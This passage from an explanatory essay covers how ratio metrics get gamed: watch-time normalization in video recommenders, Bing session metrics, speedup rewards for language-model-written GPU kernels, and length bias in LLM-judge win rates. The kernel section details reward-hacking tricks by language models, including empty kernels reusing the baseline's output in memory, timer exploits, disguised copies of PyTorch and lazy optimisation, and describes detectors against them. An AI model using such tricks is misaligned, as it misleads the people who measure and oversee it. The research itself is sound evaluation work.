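Ranking by length alone achieved 96% of the best model's improvement over random order and beat two of the seven trained models on watch time. AFM scored worst of the seven on watch time but had the fewest bad cases. Zheng and colleagues also broke down two models' recommendations by length. Videos of 60 seconds, the longest in the data, made up more than half of the recommendations, and videos under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%.

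The last video people watch before leaving WeChat Channels tends to be longer than the others. Quan and colleagues take this as evidence that long videos tire viewers, but it would happen even without fatigue. Long videos take up more of the viewing time, so someone who closes the app at a random moment is more likely to be in the middle of a long video than a short one.

### Dividing by duration

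An obvious correction is to divide watch time by the video's duration. This gives the watch ratio, the share of the video that one viewer watched. A related measure, the completion rate, is the share of viewings that reach the end. Both favour short videos, the opposite of the bias in watch time. Zheng and colleagues found that people watch a larger percentage of short videos on average, and *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts.

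The division overcorrects because watch time rises with duration but less than proportionally. Viewers need a few seconds to decide whether they like any video. Someone who gives every video three seconds before swiping has watched 30% of a 10-second video and 1% of a five-minute one, with no interest in either. Quan and colleagues found that average watch time is nearly linear in duration $d$. If it is about $a + bd$, where $a$ is a few seconds that people give to anything, the average watch ratio is

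$$\frac{a + bd}{d} = b + \frac{a}{d},$$

which falls as videos get longer. A recommender that maximises this ratio can therefore gain by selecting videos with small denominators.

If a viewer watches a 10-second video to the end and leaves a five-minute video after 75 seconds, the long video has the higher watch time but the lower watch ratio, at 25% compared with 100%. Staying for 165 seconds would have raised the long video's ratio only to 55%, although few people may watch that much of a five-minute video.

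Video makers have asked YouTube's staff whether it is better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. According to Search Engine Journal, a YouTube vice president answered that the company's data suggest people tend to be more satisfied when they watch a larger share of a video, but that whether share or minutes watched matters more varies by viewer and by video.

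### Comparing videos of similar length

Both measures ignore how long people usually watch videos of that length. The repair is to compare each viewing with other viewings of similarly long videos, which serve as its matched control condition. Zheng and colleagues sort videos into bins one second wide and calculate the watch-time gain (WTG):

$$\text{WTG} = \frac{w - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $w$ is the watch time of one viewing, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of watch time for all viewings in the same duration bin. A gain of 0 means the watch time is average for videos of that length, and a gain of 1 means it is one standard deviation above average. Suppose people watch 10-second videos for 7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and five-minute videos for 45 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds.

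| Viewing | Watch time | Watch ratio | Watch-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the 10-second video | 10 s | 100% | +1.0 |
| 75 seconds of the five-minute video | 75 s | 25% | +0.5 |
| 165 seconds of the five-minute video | 165 s | 55% | +2.0 |

The short video now ranks above the long one when the long one is watched for 75 seconds, and below it when the long one is watched for 165 seconds. Ranking by watch time would put the long video first in both cases, and ranking by watch ratio would put the short one first in both.

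Zheng and colleagues trained models to predict this gain instead of watch time. They removed duration from the inputs, but a model can still infer it from other features, such as a video's category. So they added a second model that estimates a video's duration from the predicted gain, and trained the recommender to make those estimates inaccurate. In the two models whose recommendations they had broken down by length, switching the target to the gain cut the share of 60-second videos from more than half to about 19%.

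With the full method, the average gain of the top ten recommendations rose several-fold for most models, for example from 0.021 to 0.133 with one model on WeChat. This test favours the method because the method trains on the same quantity that the test measures. Bad cases, a more independent check, fell by about 7% on WeChat and by 10% to 18% on data from Kuaishou. Zheng and colleagues left a live test for future work.

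A matched measure also cannot show that viewers prefer one video length to another, even if they do, because matching sets the average gain in each bin to zero. Whether this matters depends on how much of the link between duration and watch time reflects real preference.

Zhan and colleagues treat the link differently. They say that duration affects watch time directly, because people naturally spend longer on longer videos, and that it also affects which videos the platform shows. They want to keep the first effect and remove the second. Their method divides viewings by duration into groups of equal size and converts each watch time to its percentile within its group. A single model, $h$, then predicts the percentile for a user $u$ and a video $v$. To get a prediction in seconds, the method looks up the watch time at that percentile in the video's own group, $k$:

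$$\hat{w} = \Phi_k^{-1}(h(u,v))$$

where $\Phi_k$ gives the percentile of each watch time in the group. Because the platform then ranks videos by predicted seconds, a five-minute video with an average percentile can still outrank a 10-second video that the viewer would love. The method makes watch-time predictions more accurate, whereas Zheng and colleagues replace watch time as the target.

### How many groups to use

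Zhan and colleagues trained their method on 1.2 billion Kuaishou viewings and tested it on about 135 million. They measured how often a model correctly picked which of two viewings by the same person lasted longer, so guessing would score 50%. A model that predicted watch time directly in seconds scored 63.8%.

| Number of duration groups | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
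| Pairs in the right order | 65.6% | 65.8% | 66.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

Using a single group involves no matching by duration, but it already scores 1.8 points above direct prediction. Using thirty groups adds only one more point, so most of the improvement came from predicting percentiles instead of seconds.

Adding groups helps at first because the videos in each group are closer in length, so a viewing's percentile depends less on duration. According to Zhan and colleagues, performance then falls because each group has fewer viewings, which makes its percentiles less accurate. That loss of accuracy may not fully explain their results. With 100 groups, each would still contain about 12 million training viewings, enough to estimate a percentile to within a few hundredths of a point if the viewings were independent. The actual error would be larger because many viewings come from the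 same popular videos, but abrupt changes in percentile at group boundaries may also have made the percentiles harder for the model to learn.

Groups need not be the same size. Quan and colleagues set their group boundaries where the completion rate changed, which divided Kuaishou videos of up to 59 seconds into five groups.

In a one-day live test on Kuaishou, a version of Zhan and colleagues' method with 30 groups and an extra adjustment for duration increased total watch time by 0.746% compared with direct prediction. More than 15 million people, 5% of users, received this version. The gain was large for the platform, where changes to the algorithms bring an average improvement of around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Better predictions led people to watch more, but a one-day test of watch time is weak evidence of whether they liked the videos more.

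### What a finished video hides

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, object that duration matching misreads viewings that reach the end. Two people may both finish a 30-second video, one just satisfied and the other wanting several more minutes. Both have a watch time of 30 seconds. Zhao and colleagues define counterfactual watch time, $w^c$, as how long a person would have watched if the video had been long enough. Ignoring replays, the platform observes only

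$$w = \min(w^c, d).$$

In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people who finished a video liked or forwarded it more often if it was long. If finishing always meant the same level of interest, this rate should not depend on length. People also replayed short videos more often, which suggests that some of them wanted to keep watching after the video ended.

Watch-time gain may undervalue short videos that people love. In the example above, nobody can score more than +1.0 on the 10-second video without replaying it, while a five-minute video can reach +4.25. Percentiles may instead overvalue short videos that people merely finish, because they put everyone who finishes at or near the top of the group.

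Zhao and colleagues use a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with observations that end too early. Their model is trained to match the observed watch time when a viewer stops before the end of a video. When a viewer finishes, the model treats the video's length as the minimum time the viewer wanted to watch and learns how much to add.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on WeChat data, where viewers finished 45.5% of videos. With two of three model designs, both matching methods, theirs and the percentile method, ordered viewings by watch time less accurately than direct prediction. With the third design, both beat direct prediction, and the percentile method slightly beat theirs. The objection is therefore sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the model. In a one-week live test on a commercial platform, Zhao and colleagues' method raised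 mean watch time by 2.9%.

### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have since begun to use duration matching to train their recommenders. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that uses it to calculate a reward for reinforcement learning. The system compares each viewing only with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length, using wider duration groups for longer videos. It calculates the percentile of the new viewing's playing time within its group, then gives +1 to the viewings with the top quarter of percentiles in each training batch. A viewing with an explicit "dislike" gets −1, and all others get zero. Matching within one person's history removes differences between patient and impatient viewers, but it makes small groups a more serious problem. If someone has watched only four videos of about five minutes, the percentile can take only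 five values.

The report suggests that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking" that affects rewards from a learned model, but its own live tests suggest more caution. When Kuaishou trained the system only on viewings of videos chosen by its older recommender, watch time rose by 1.05% compared with the previous version of OneRec, but the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9% and comments fell by 5%. When it added viewings of OneRec's own recommendations, videos viewed rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%, while watch time rose by less than 1.05%. Using real feedback removes the errors of a learned reward model, but playing time is still a proxy.

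Bergen and Shaw report that in 2016 YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm to focus on satisfaction, which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. These signals can mislead too, because loyal fans give glowing responses to videos that other people find harmful, and groups of viewers sometimes coordinate their dislikes.

Chang and colleagues combine several such signals in a model for YouTube Shorts. One part of the model predicts each signal, such as a completed viewing or a like, from the video's duration, the viewing session and the user's general habits. A second part uses all the available information to predict what the first part missed. YouTube's ranking formula uses a score from this second part as one of its main inputs. The model extends duration matching to other influences without sorting viewings into groups. In a 14-day live test, it raised YouTube's main measure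 of viewer enjoyment, which the paper does not define, by 2.67%.

The new model was slightly worse than the old one at predicting which videos people would finish. It did better on videos longer than 60 seconds and worse on shorter ones. Chang and colleagues argue that the old model's accuracy was inflated because it relied on people finishing short videos more often. If they are right, a designer who judged the models only by how well they predicted completion would have wrongly kept the old one.

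### When worse results increase use

All these methods assume that, among videos of similar length, more watching is a good sign. A similar assumption can fail in web search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which users were randomly assigned to different versions of the service. A bug gave one group very poor search results. Queries per user in that group rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements in place of the poor results.

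The ratios rose because people were having more trouble, which increased the numerators. Random assignment fixed the denominator, the number of users in each group, so the bug could not raise the ratios by driving users out of the count. Both increases looked like success because Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

Kohavi and colleagues break down the number of queries per month into three parts:

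$$\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of the experiment determines the number of users, so that number cannot be used to judge which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a low number may mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

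Suppose someone uses Bing in ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. If worse results lead them to make an average of 2.5 queries in only nine sessions, total queries rise to 22.5 because the results got worse, while sessions per user correctly shows a decline. YouTube's 2012 goal of longer viewing sessions has the same ambiguity, since someone may keep watching because they haven't yet found what they wanted.

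Sessions per user has a weakness too. A person who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later creates two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count the tasks that each user brought to Bing, but they had no good way to identify those tasks.

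## Speedup over a baseline in GPU code

Speedup looks like an unusually safe ratio to reward, because the task stays the same and a computer can check the answer. Bing's engineers, by contrast, could not tell what each user wanted to find.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Most researchers never write one, since PyTorch, a popular programming library, supplies ready-made kernels for common operations. An expert can often write faster ones, for example by fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Such experts are scarce, so several groups have tried to get language models to write faster kernels.

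They score each new kernel by its speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

If PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 4, the speedup is 1.5×. The speedup counts only if the new kernel's outputs match PyTorch's, within a small tolerance, on randomly generated inputs. The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs from Stanford. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks.

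In the help desk example, a smaller denominator meant fewer customers served. Here the denominator is the kernel's measured running time, which the designer wants to shrink. But a kernel can also shrink it by skipping the work, and the ratio has no upper limit as the measured time approaches zero.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system for writing kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search in which several language models propose kernels and the system tests and times them. The system then shows the models up to five correct kernels, from slowest to fastest, and prompts them for a better one. Nobody trained the models on speedup, so the only pressure to raise it came from selection among their proposals.

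The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those 186. The median across all 250 tasks was 1.34×, so leaving out the failures raised it. The extreme results drew attention. The report gave speedups of 50× or more for some operations, and the company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

Outsiders soon ran the kernels themselves. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a post on X reporting that one example, for which Sakana had claimed a 150× speedup, was actually three times slower than the baseline. The original measurement was therefore too high by a factor of about 450. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted news story, quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. Beyer added that Sakana's two benchmark runs gave wildly different results,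 which should have made the team stop and think.

Sakana published a correction the day after the report, blaming a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that had let some of the kernels get past the correctness check. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, explains how a shortcut of this type works. The test runs PyTorch's version first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then does nothing, and the test reads its "output" from the same region of memory. An empty kernel takes almost no time, so the trick passes the correctness check and also drives the denominator of the speedup ratio towards zero.

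Seven months later the company published a stricter benchmark. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average speedup of 3.13× for a revised system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2. When they removed tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49×. Some of the fake speedups were between 50× and 120×. If the average is an arithmetic mean, seven fakes at 50× among 200 tasks would be enough to explain the difference.

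### Four places to cheat a stopwatch

A speedup measurement uses a timer, a correctness check, a baseline and a set of inputs, and people have found ways to game each of them.

The timer is vulnerable because the computer's main processor launches a kernel on the GPU and moves on without waiting for it to finish. If the test stops its clock before the GPU has finished, it measures little more than the launch. A kernel can also do its work in one stream, or queue of GPU tasks, while the test times another. The remedy is to stop the clock only after all work on the GPU has finished, and to repeat the measurement.

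Even when the timer works correctly, the measured speedup can be misleading if the task is too small. The Stanford lab found dozens of tasks that ran in microseconds, where launching the kernel could take up most of the measured time. One simple operation took 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 milliseconds of that was launch time, a new kernel that did the calculation twice as fast would show a speedup of only 1.13×. The lab enlarged this task until it took about 7 milliseconds, and aimed for between 1 and 15 milliseconds for every task in Levels 1 and 2.

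The correctness check fails when a kernel can produce an acceptable output without doing the calculation. A kernel can reuse the answer in memory, or return zeros when the right output is close enough to zero to fall within the tolerance. Some tasks also had constant answers. One took the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of $n$ numbers into shares that add up to one. The mean is always $1/n$, so a kernel can return it without reading the input. This is correct, and a good programmer might well do the same, so the flaw is in the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dropped 43 tasks for flaws of this kind. The Stanford lab instead repaired most of the flawed tasks, and kept some odd-looking ones because real programs contain similar operations.

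A baseline can be slow, which inflates the speedup of any code compared with it. PyTorch offers two baselines. Eager mode runs each operation as it comes, while torch.compile first analyses the whole program to try to generate faster code. In Sakana's February results, the median speedup on Level 1 was 1.13× over eager mode but 2.53× over compiled code, because compiling can slow down simple tasks. On Level 3, it was 1.29× over eager mode but 0.92× over compiled code. The kernels were the same in each comparison, so anyone free to choose the baseline could have reported either a gain or a loss on Level 3.

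KernelBench tests each task at a single input size. A kernel may run fast at that size and fail at others, or rely on patterns in the test data. The Stanford lab added a tool that draws inputs from several probability distributions, but left the old distribution as the default. Lange and colleagues' newer benchmark tests kernels with several input settings and starting states.

All of these can be checked at once against the chip's physical limits, which set a minimum for the running time in the speedup's denominator. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second in the chosen number format, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. Any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds, the larger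 of the two, must be wrong. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, no real speedup could exceed 1.45×. The check catches only impossibly fast times, so a fake that takes 0.15 milliseconds would pass.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (2026) describes one such system of checks, KernelGuard, which combines fixed rules, physical limits and a language model that looks for new tricks and writes further rules from the findings it is confident about. In three contests for AMD chips, hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998 after the organisers introduced KernelGuard. Both figures presumably leave out tricks that nobody recognised.

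### Correct kernels that do nothing useful

Many shortcuts produce a speedup of about 1× for no work, which is enough to game the reward if it also counts correctness. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a reward that gave each correct kernel 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. Copying PyTorch's version gets about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed gets 0.8.

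Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, sort the shortcuts they saw in training into six types. In all six, the baseline's own operations perform the actual computation.

| Type | What the submitted code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's operation directly |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch's operation, then uses a new kernel to copy the result |
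| No-op kernel | Uses new kernels to add zero or multiply by one |
| Unused output | Runs a new kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the new kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a new kernel and never calls it |

Tehrani and colleagues first trace the code from its starting point to see whether it refers to a new kernel anywhere. This catches the first and last types. To catch the other four, which do refer to a kernel, they then have GPT-5 read the code and look for known or unfamiliar tricks. They were also training GPT-5, so the judge may share some of the trained model's blind spots.

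Baronio and colleagues saw the most copying in a small model, which they attribute to how training compares attempts. In the single-turn version of their method, the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training reinforces each attempt according to how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. If 15 honest attempts fail and one copy succeeds, the copy lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. This holds whether the copy scores 1.3 points or 0.01, so a smaller reward for copying would not have helped. They switched to a stronger model, which could write some correct kernels of its own.

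The stronger model used a subtler shortcut. On Level 2 tasks, it fused the simple operations and left the slow ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this lazy optimisation. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum that took up 0.014% of the program's GPU time. Even if the kernel had taken no time, the program would have been faster by only that much. In a better solution from another attempt, the model's own kernels took up 86.15% of the time.

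Lazy optimisation scores well on a common measure, the share of kernels that are correct and at least as fast as the baseline. During training this share kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. On Level 2, AutoTriton, an earlier model, scored 30.6% on the common measure but only 9.2% at the 1.2-times threshold.

Baronio and colleagues responded by giving no reward to any code that uses PyTorch's functional operators. This rules out both copying and lazy optimisation, but also some good programs. NVIDIA's convolution library is so well optimised that the fastest solution may be to keep it and fuse the operations around it.

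Liu and colleagues instead added a second ratio to the reward, the time spent in the model's own kernels divided by the program's total GPU time. This creates an obvious temptation to write slow kernels, since they take up more of the total. Liu and colleagues reply that the new term never exceeds 1, so speedup dominates it. Their formula mostly bears this out. Let $g$ be the time in the model's kernels, $o$ the time in everything else and $T$ the baseline time. The two terms add up to

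$$\frac{T}{g+o} + \frac{g}{g+o} = \frac{T+g}{g+o},$$

which falls as $g$ rises, provided that $o$ is less than $T$. The exception comes from another safeguard. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup term at 3, so above 3× a slower kernel loses nothing on the first term and gains on the second. If the baseline takes 12 milliseconds and $g$ and $o$ are 1 millisecond each, the terms add up to 3.5. Slowing the model's kernels to 3 milliseconds raises the total to 3.75, although the program now takes twice as long. Liu and colleagues regard speedups above 3× as uncommon for current models on these tasks, so this loophole may have mattered little in their training.

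The new term and a filter that discarded most lazy attempts together substantially raised the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline. With a separate check that recorded which kernels actually ran, the share of hacked kernels on Level 2 fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%.

### Held-out tasks

All of these checks look for particular tricks. A more general test is whether an improvement carries over to tasks the system could not optimise against. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied this test to three frontier models in five agent configurations. Each agent revised its code over many steps and saw its score on a public set of evaluations. The researchers also scored the code on a held-out set the agent never saw. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the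 public score rose but the held-out score did not.

By this definition, 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, were reward hacking. The rate rose with the number of steps, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The definition behind these figures covers code that fits the public inputs too closely and code that was measured as fast by luck, as well as code that exploits a bug, so the figures don't show that the agents exploited a bug in three-quarters of the kernel tasks. An agent that keeps the best of 100 noisy measurements will tend to keep a lucky one, which is regressional failure rather than an exploit. Someone who wants faster code doesn't get the improvement in either case, but the remedies differ, because repeated timing corrects for luck and does nothing about an empty kernel.

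The study also tried self-critique, in which the agent reviews its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in its public score. On KernelBench, this cut the hacking rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it did not consistently reduce hacking and in some settings increased it. Checking after a large jump makes sense for speedup, where an extreme ratio is suspicious, but it would miss the lazy kernel that gains 1%.

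Held-out tasks can show whether a speedup extends to new inputs only if the timer is sound. If they use the same faulty timer as the public tasks, a kernel that exploits the fault will show a false speedup on both sets.

### Changing the shape of the reward

Another approach leaves the measurement alone and limits how much an extreme ratio can earn. Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argue that raw speedup gives too much weight to outliers and easy tasks, since some operations leave far more room for improvement than others. They replaced it with four levels:

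- −1 for a wrong output;
- 1 for a correct kernel that clears neither of the bars below;
- 2 for a correct kernel that takes over 5% less time than eager PyTorch;
- 3 for one that also takes over 5% less time than compiled PyTorch.

They trained one version of their model with these levels and another with raw speedup over compiled PyTorch, and tested both on KernelBench.

| Result on all 250 tasks | Raw speedup | Four levels |
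|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than eager PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than compiled PyTorch | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speedup over eager | 1.70× | 2.60× |
| Geometric mean speedup over compiled | 1.25× | 2.11× |

The reward that stopped increasing beyond a 5% speedup produced the larger speedups. Dai and colleagues attribute this to clear targets being easier to learn from than noisy ratios. The incentives probably helped too. Under raw speedup, improving an easy task from 5× to 6× adds 1 point, while improving a hard one from 0.95× to 1.1× adds only 0.15. Under the four levels, the first change adds nothing and the second adds at least 1 point if compiled PyTorch is the stronger baseline. The experiment changed the levels, the margin and the number of baselines together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

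The 5% margin keeps small timing errors from counting as progress, and the second baseline stops a kernel from getting full marks by beating one weak baseline. A kernel that only appears to beat both baselines still gets the maximum 3 points, so Dai and colleagues also locked the testing scripts, blocked calls to PyTorch's functional operators during execution, and checked outputs on five random inputs.

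*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) keeps a graded reward but uses the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, clipped to between −0.5 and 4. Each doubling of the speedup adds one point, up to a speedup of 16×. The table compares this reward with the others, leaving out terms unrelated to correctness or speedup. It assumes a correct output and, for Dai and colleagues, the same speedup over both baselines.

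| Measured speedup | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 4× | 16× | 150× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues (raw) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 16.3 | 150.3 |
| Liu and colleagues (clipped) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tehrani and colleagues (S-shaped curve) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mahmud and colleagues (logged and clipped) | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dai and colleagues (four levels) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

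If the reward is the raw speedup, a fake 150× earns 75 times as much as a real 2×. Clipping at 16× reduces that to 8 times, taking logarithms reduces it to about 7, and doing both reduces it to 4. Clipping leaves ratios below the limit unchanged, so with clipping alone a fake 16× would still earn as much as eight real kernels at 2×. Taking logarithms reduces the advantage of large ratios throughout the range but sets no upper limit. Mahmud and colleagues always use the two together, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

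The right place to clip the speedup depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare GPU code with other GPU code, where a speedup above 3× is rare. Mahmud and colleagues also translate ordinary C programs into GPU code, and their system's geometric mean speedup on those programs is 11×. A limit of 3× would have given most of them the same reward.

Flattening can also change how much speed counts relative to the rest of the reward. Mahmud and colleagues subtract twice the share of tests that a kernel fails. With five tests, a kernel that fails one scores −0.4. A correct kernel that runs at 0.7 times the baseline's speed scores −0.5, so the wrong kernel scores higher unless the reward's separate score for code structure makes up the difference.

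### Speedups that were real

Some of the progress was real. On Sakana's stricter benchmark, Lange and colleagues' newer system still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch. Tehrani and colleagues' full agent, which searches over many attempts, solved 97.4% of an extended KernelBench and beat PyTorch's compiler on 72.9% of the problems, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.12×. Dai and colleagues' 2.11× speedup over compiled code came from a model trained on separate tasks, from which they had removed close matches to the test.

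Speedup figures are hard to compare because researchers often average over correct kernels only, so a model that fails the hard tasks leaves them out of its average. Tehrani and colleagues' training raised the share of correct single attempts from 43.7% to 77.0% but the mean speedup only from 0.73× to 0.81×, partly because the newly solved problems were harder. To compare models more fairly, they recalculated the mean over problems that every model had solved. Mahmud and colleagues report 6.41× on KernelBench against 1.10× for Kevin, but the Kevin figure matches Baronio and colleagues' result on a different set of 100 tasks, where failures counted as zero.

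A stronger baseline can also turn a measured speedup into a slowdown. According to Turing, an AI services company, Meta's KernelBench-Verified let the baseline use a faster, less precise number format and tested kernels on hidden kinds of input. The best model's mean speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average.

The correctness check has improved the most. The 2026 programme of PLDI, a conference on programming languages, lists a talk on verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks, produced almost entirely by AI coding agents. Verification means a computer has checked a proof that the code meets its specification, so an empty kernel or one that works only on the test inputs cannot pass. The proof does not cover speed, so the designer still needs a sound timer and a fair baseline to measure it.

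## Win rates against a reference answer

A computer can check whether a GPU kernel multiplied two matrices correctly, but not whether a travel plan or letter of apology is good. For open-ended tasks like these, developers compare two answers to see which is better. Human opinions are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use another language model, called the judge, to choose.

A model's win rate is the number of comparisons it wins divided by the number it takes part in. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how a popular benchmark, AlpacaEval, measures it. For each of 805 fixed instructions, the model under test, $m$, and a baseline model, $b$, both write an answer. The judge sees the instruction $x$ and the two answers, $z_m$ and $z_b$, in random order, and gives a probability $f$ that $m$'s answer is better. The win rate is the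 average of these probabilities:

$$\text{win rate}(m, b) = \frac{100}{805} \sum_x f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

In 2024 both the baseline and the judge were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

The denominator is always 805, so a model cannot gain by skipping hard instructions, the way the help-desk agent gained by refusing tickets. But the number of wins depends on the opponent. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on human preferences with a standard method. The trained model won 11% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 79% with a copy of itself from before that training.

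The win rate also depends on the judge. An older GPT-4 scored 30.2% against the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 34.3% with Mistral Large and 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus. Dubois and colleagues compared five models, and all three judges ranked them in the same order, so here the ranking was more reliable than the percentages.

The score also depends on the prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained models on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Increasing the share of this data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a test built from similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

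### Longer answers won more often

AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for their length, because people had shown a preference for long answers similar to the judge's in the data its designers analysed. Once developers were using the benchmark as a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit the judge's preference much further than a person's.

Dubois and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for as much detail as possible, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%. A request to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, behind Mixtral's 18.3%, but scored 24.4% when asked for detail.

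### Setting the length difference to zero

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. The idea resembles duration matching for videos, but here the matched answers don't exist. The method has to estimate how the judge would have treated them, using a regression:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

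The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number $t$ into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's quality relative to the baseline. The middle term captures the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$, given by $\gamma_x$.

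The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term.
4. Calculate the probability of winning on each instruction and average the results.

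Suppose that, for one instruction, the quality term is −0.5, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the difficulty term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or about 0.61. The total is then 0.11, which gives a 53% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order. The evidence for an improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's own analysis later found that its human voters also tended to favour longer answers, so the judge's preference for length was probably stronger than theirs.

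The correction also made padding less effective, though more for some models than for others.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
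| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
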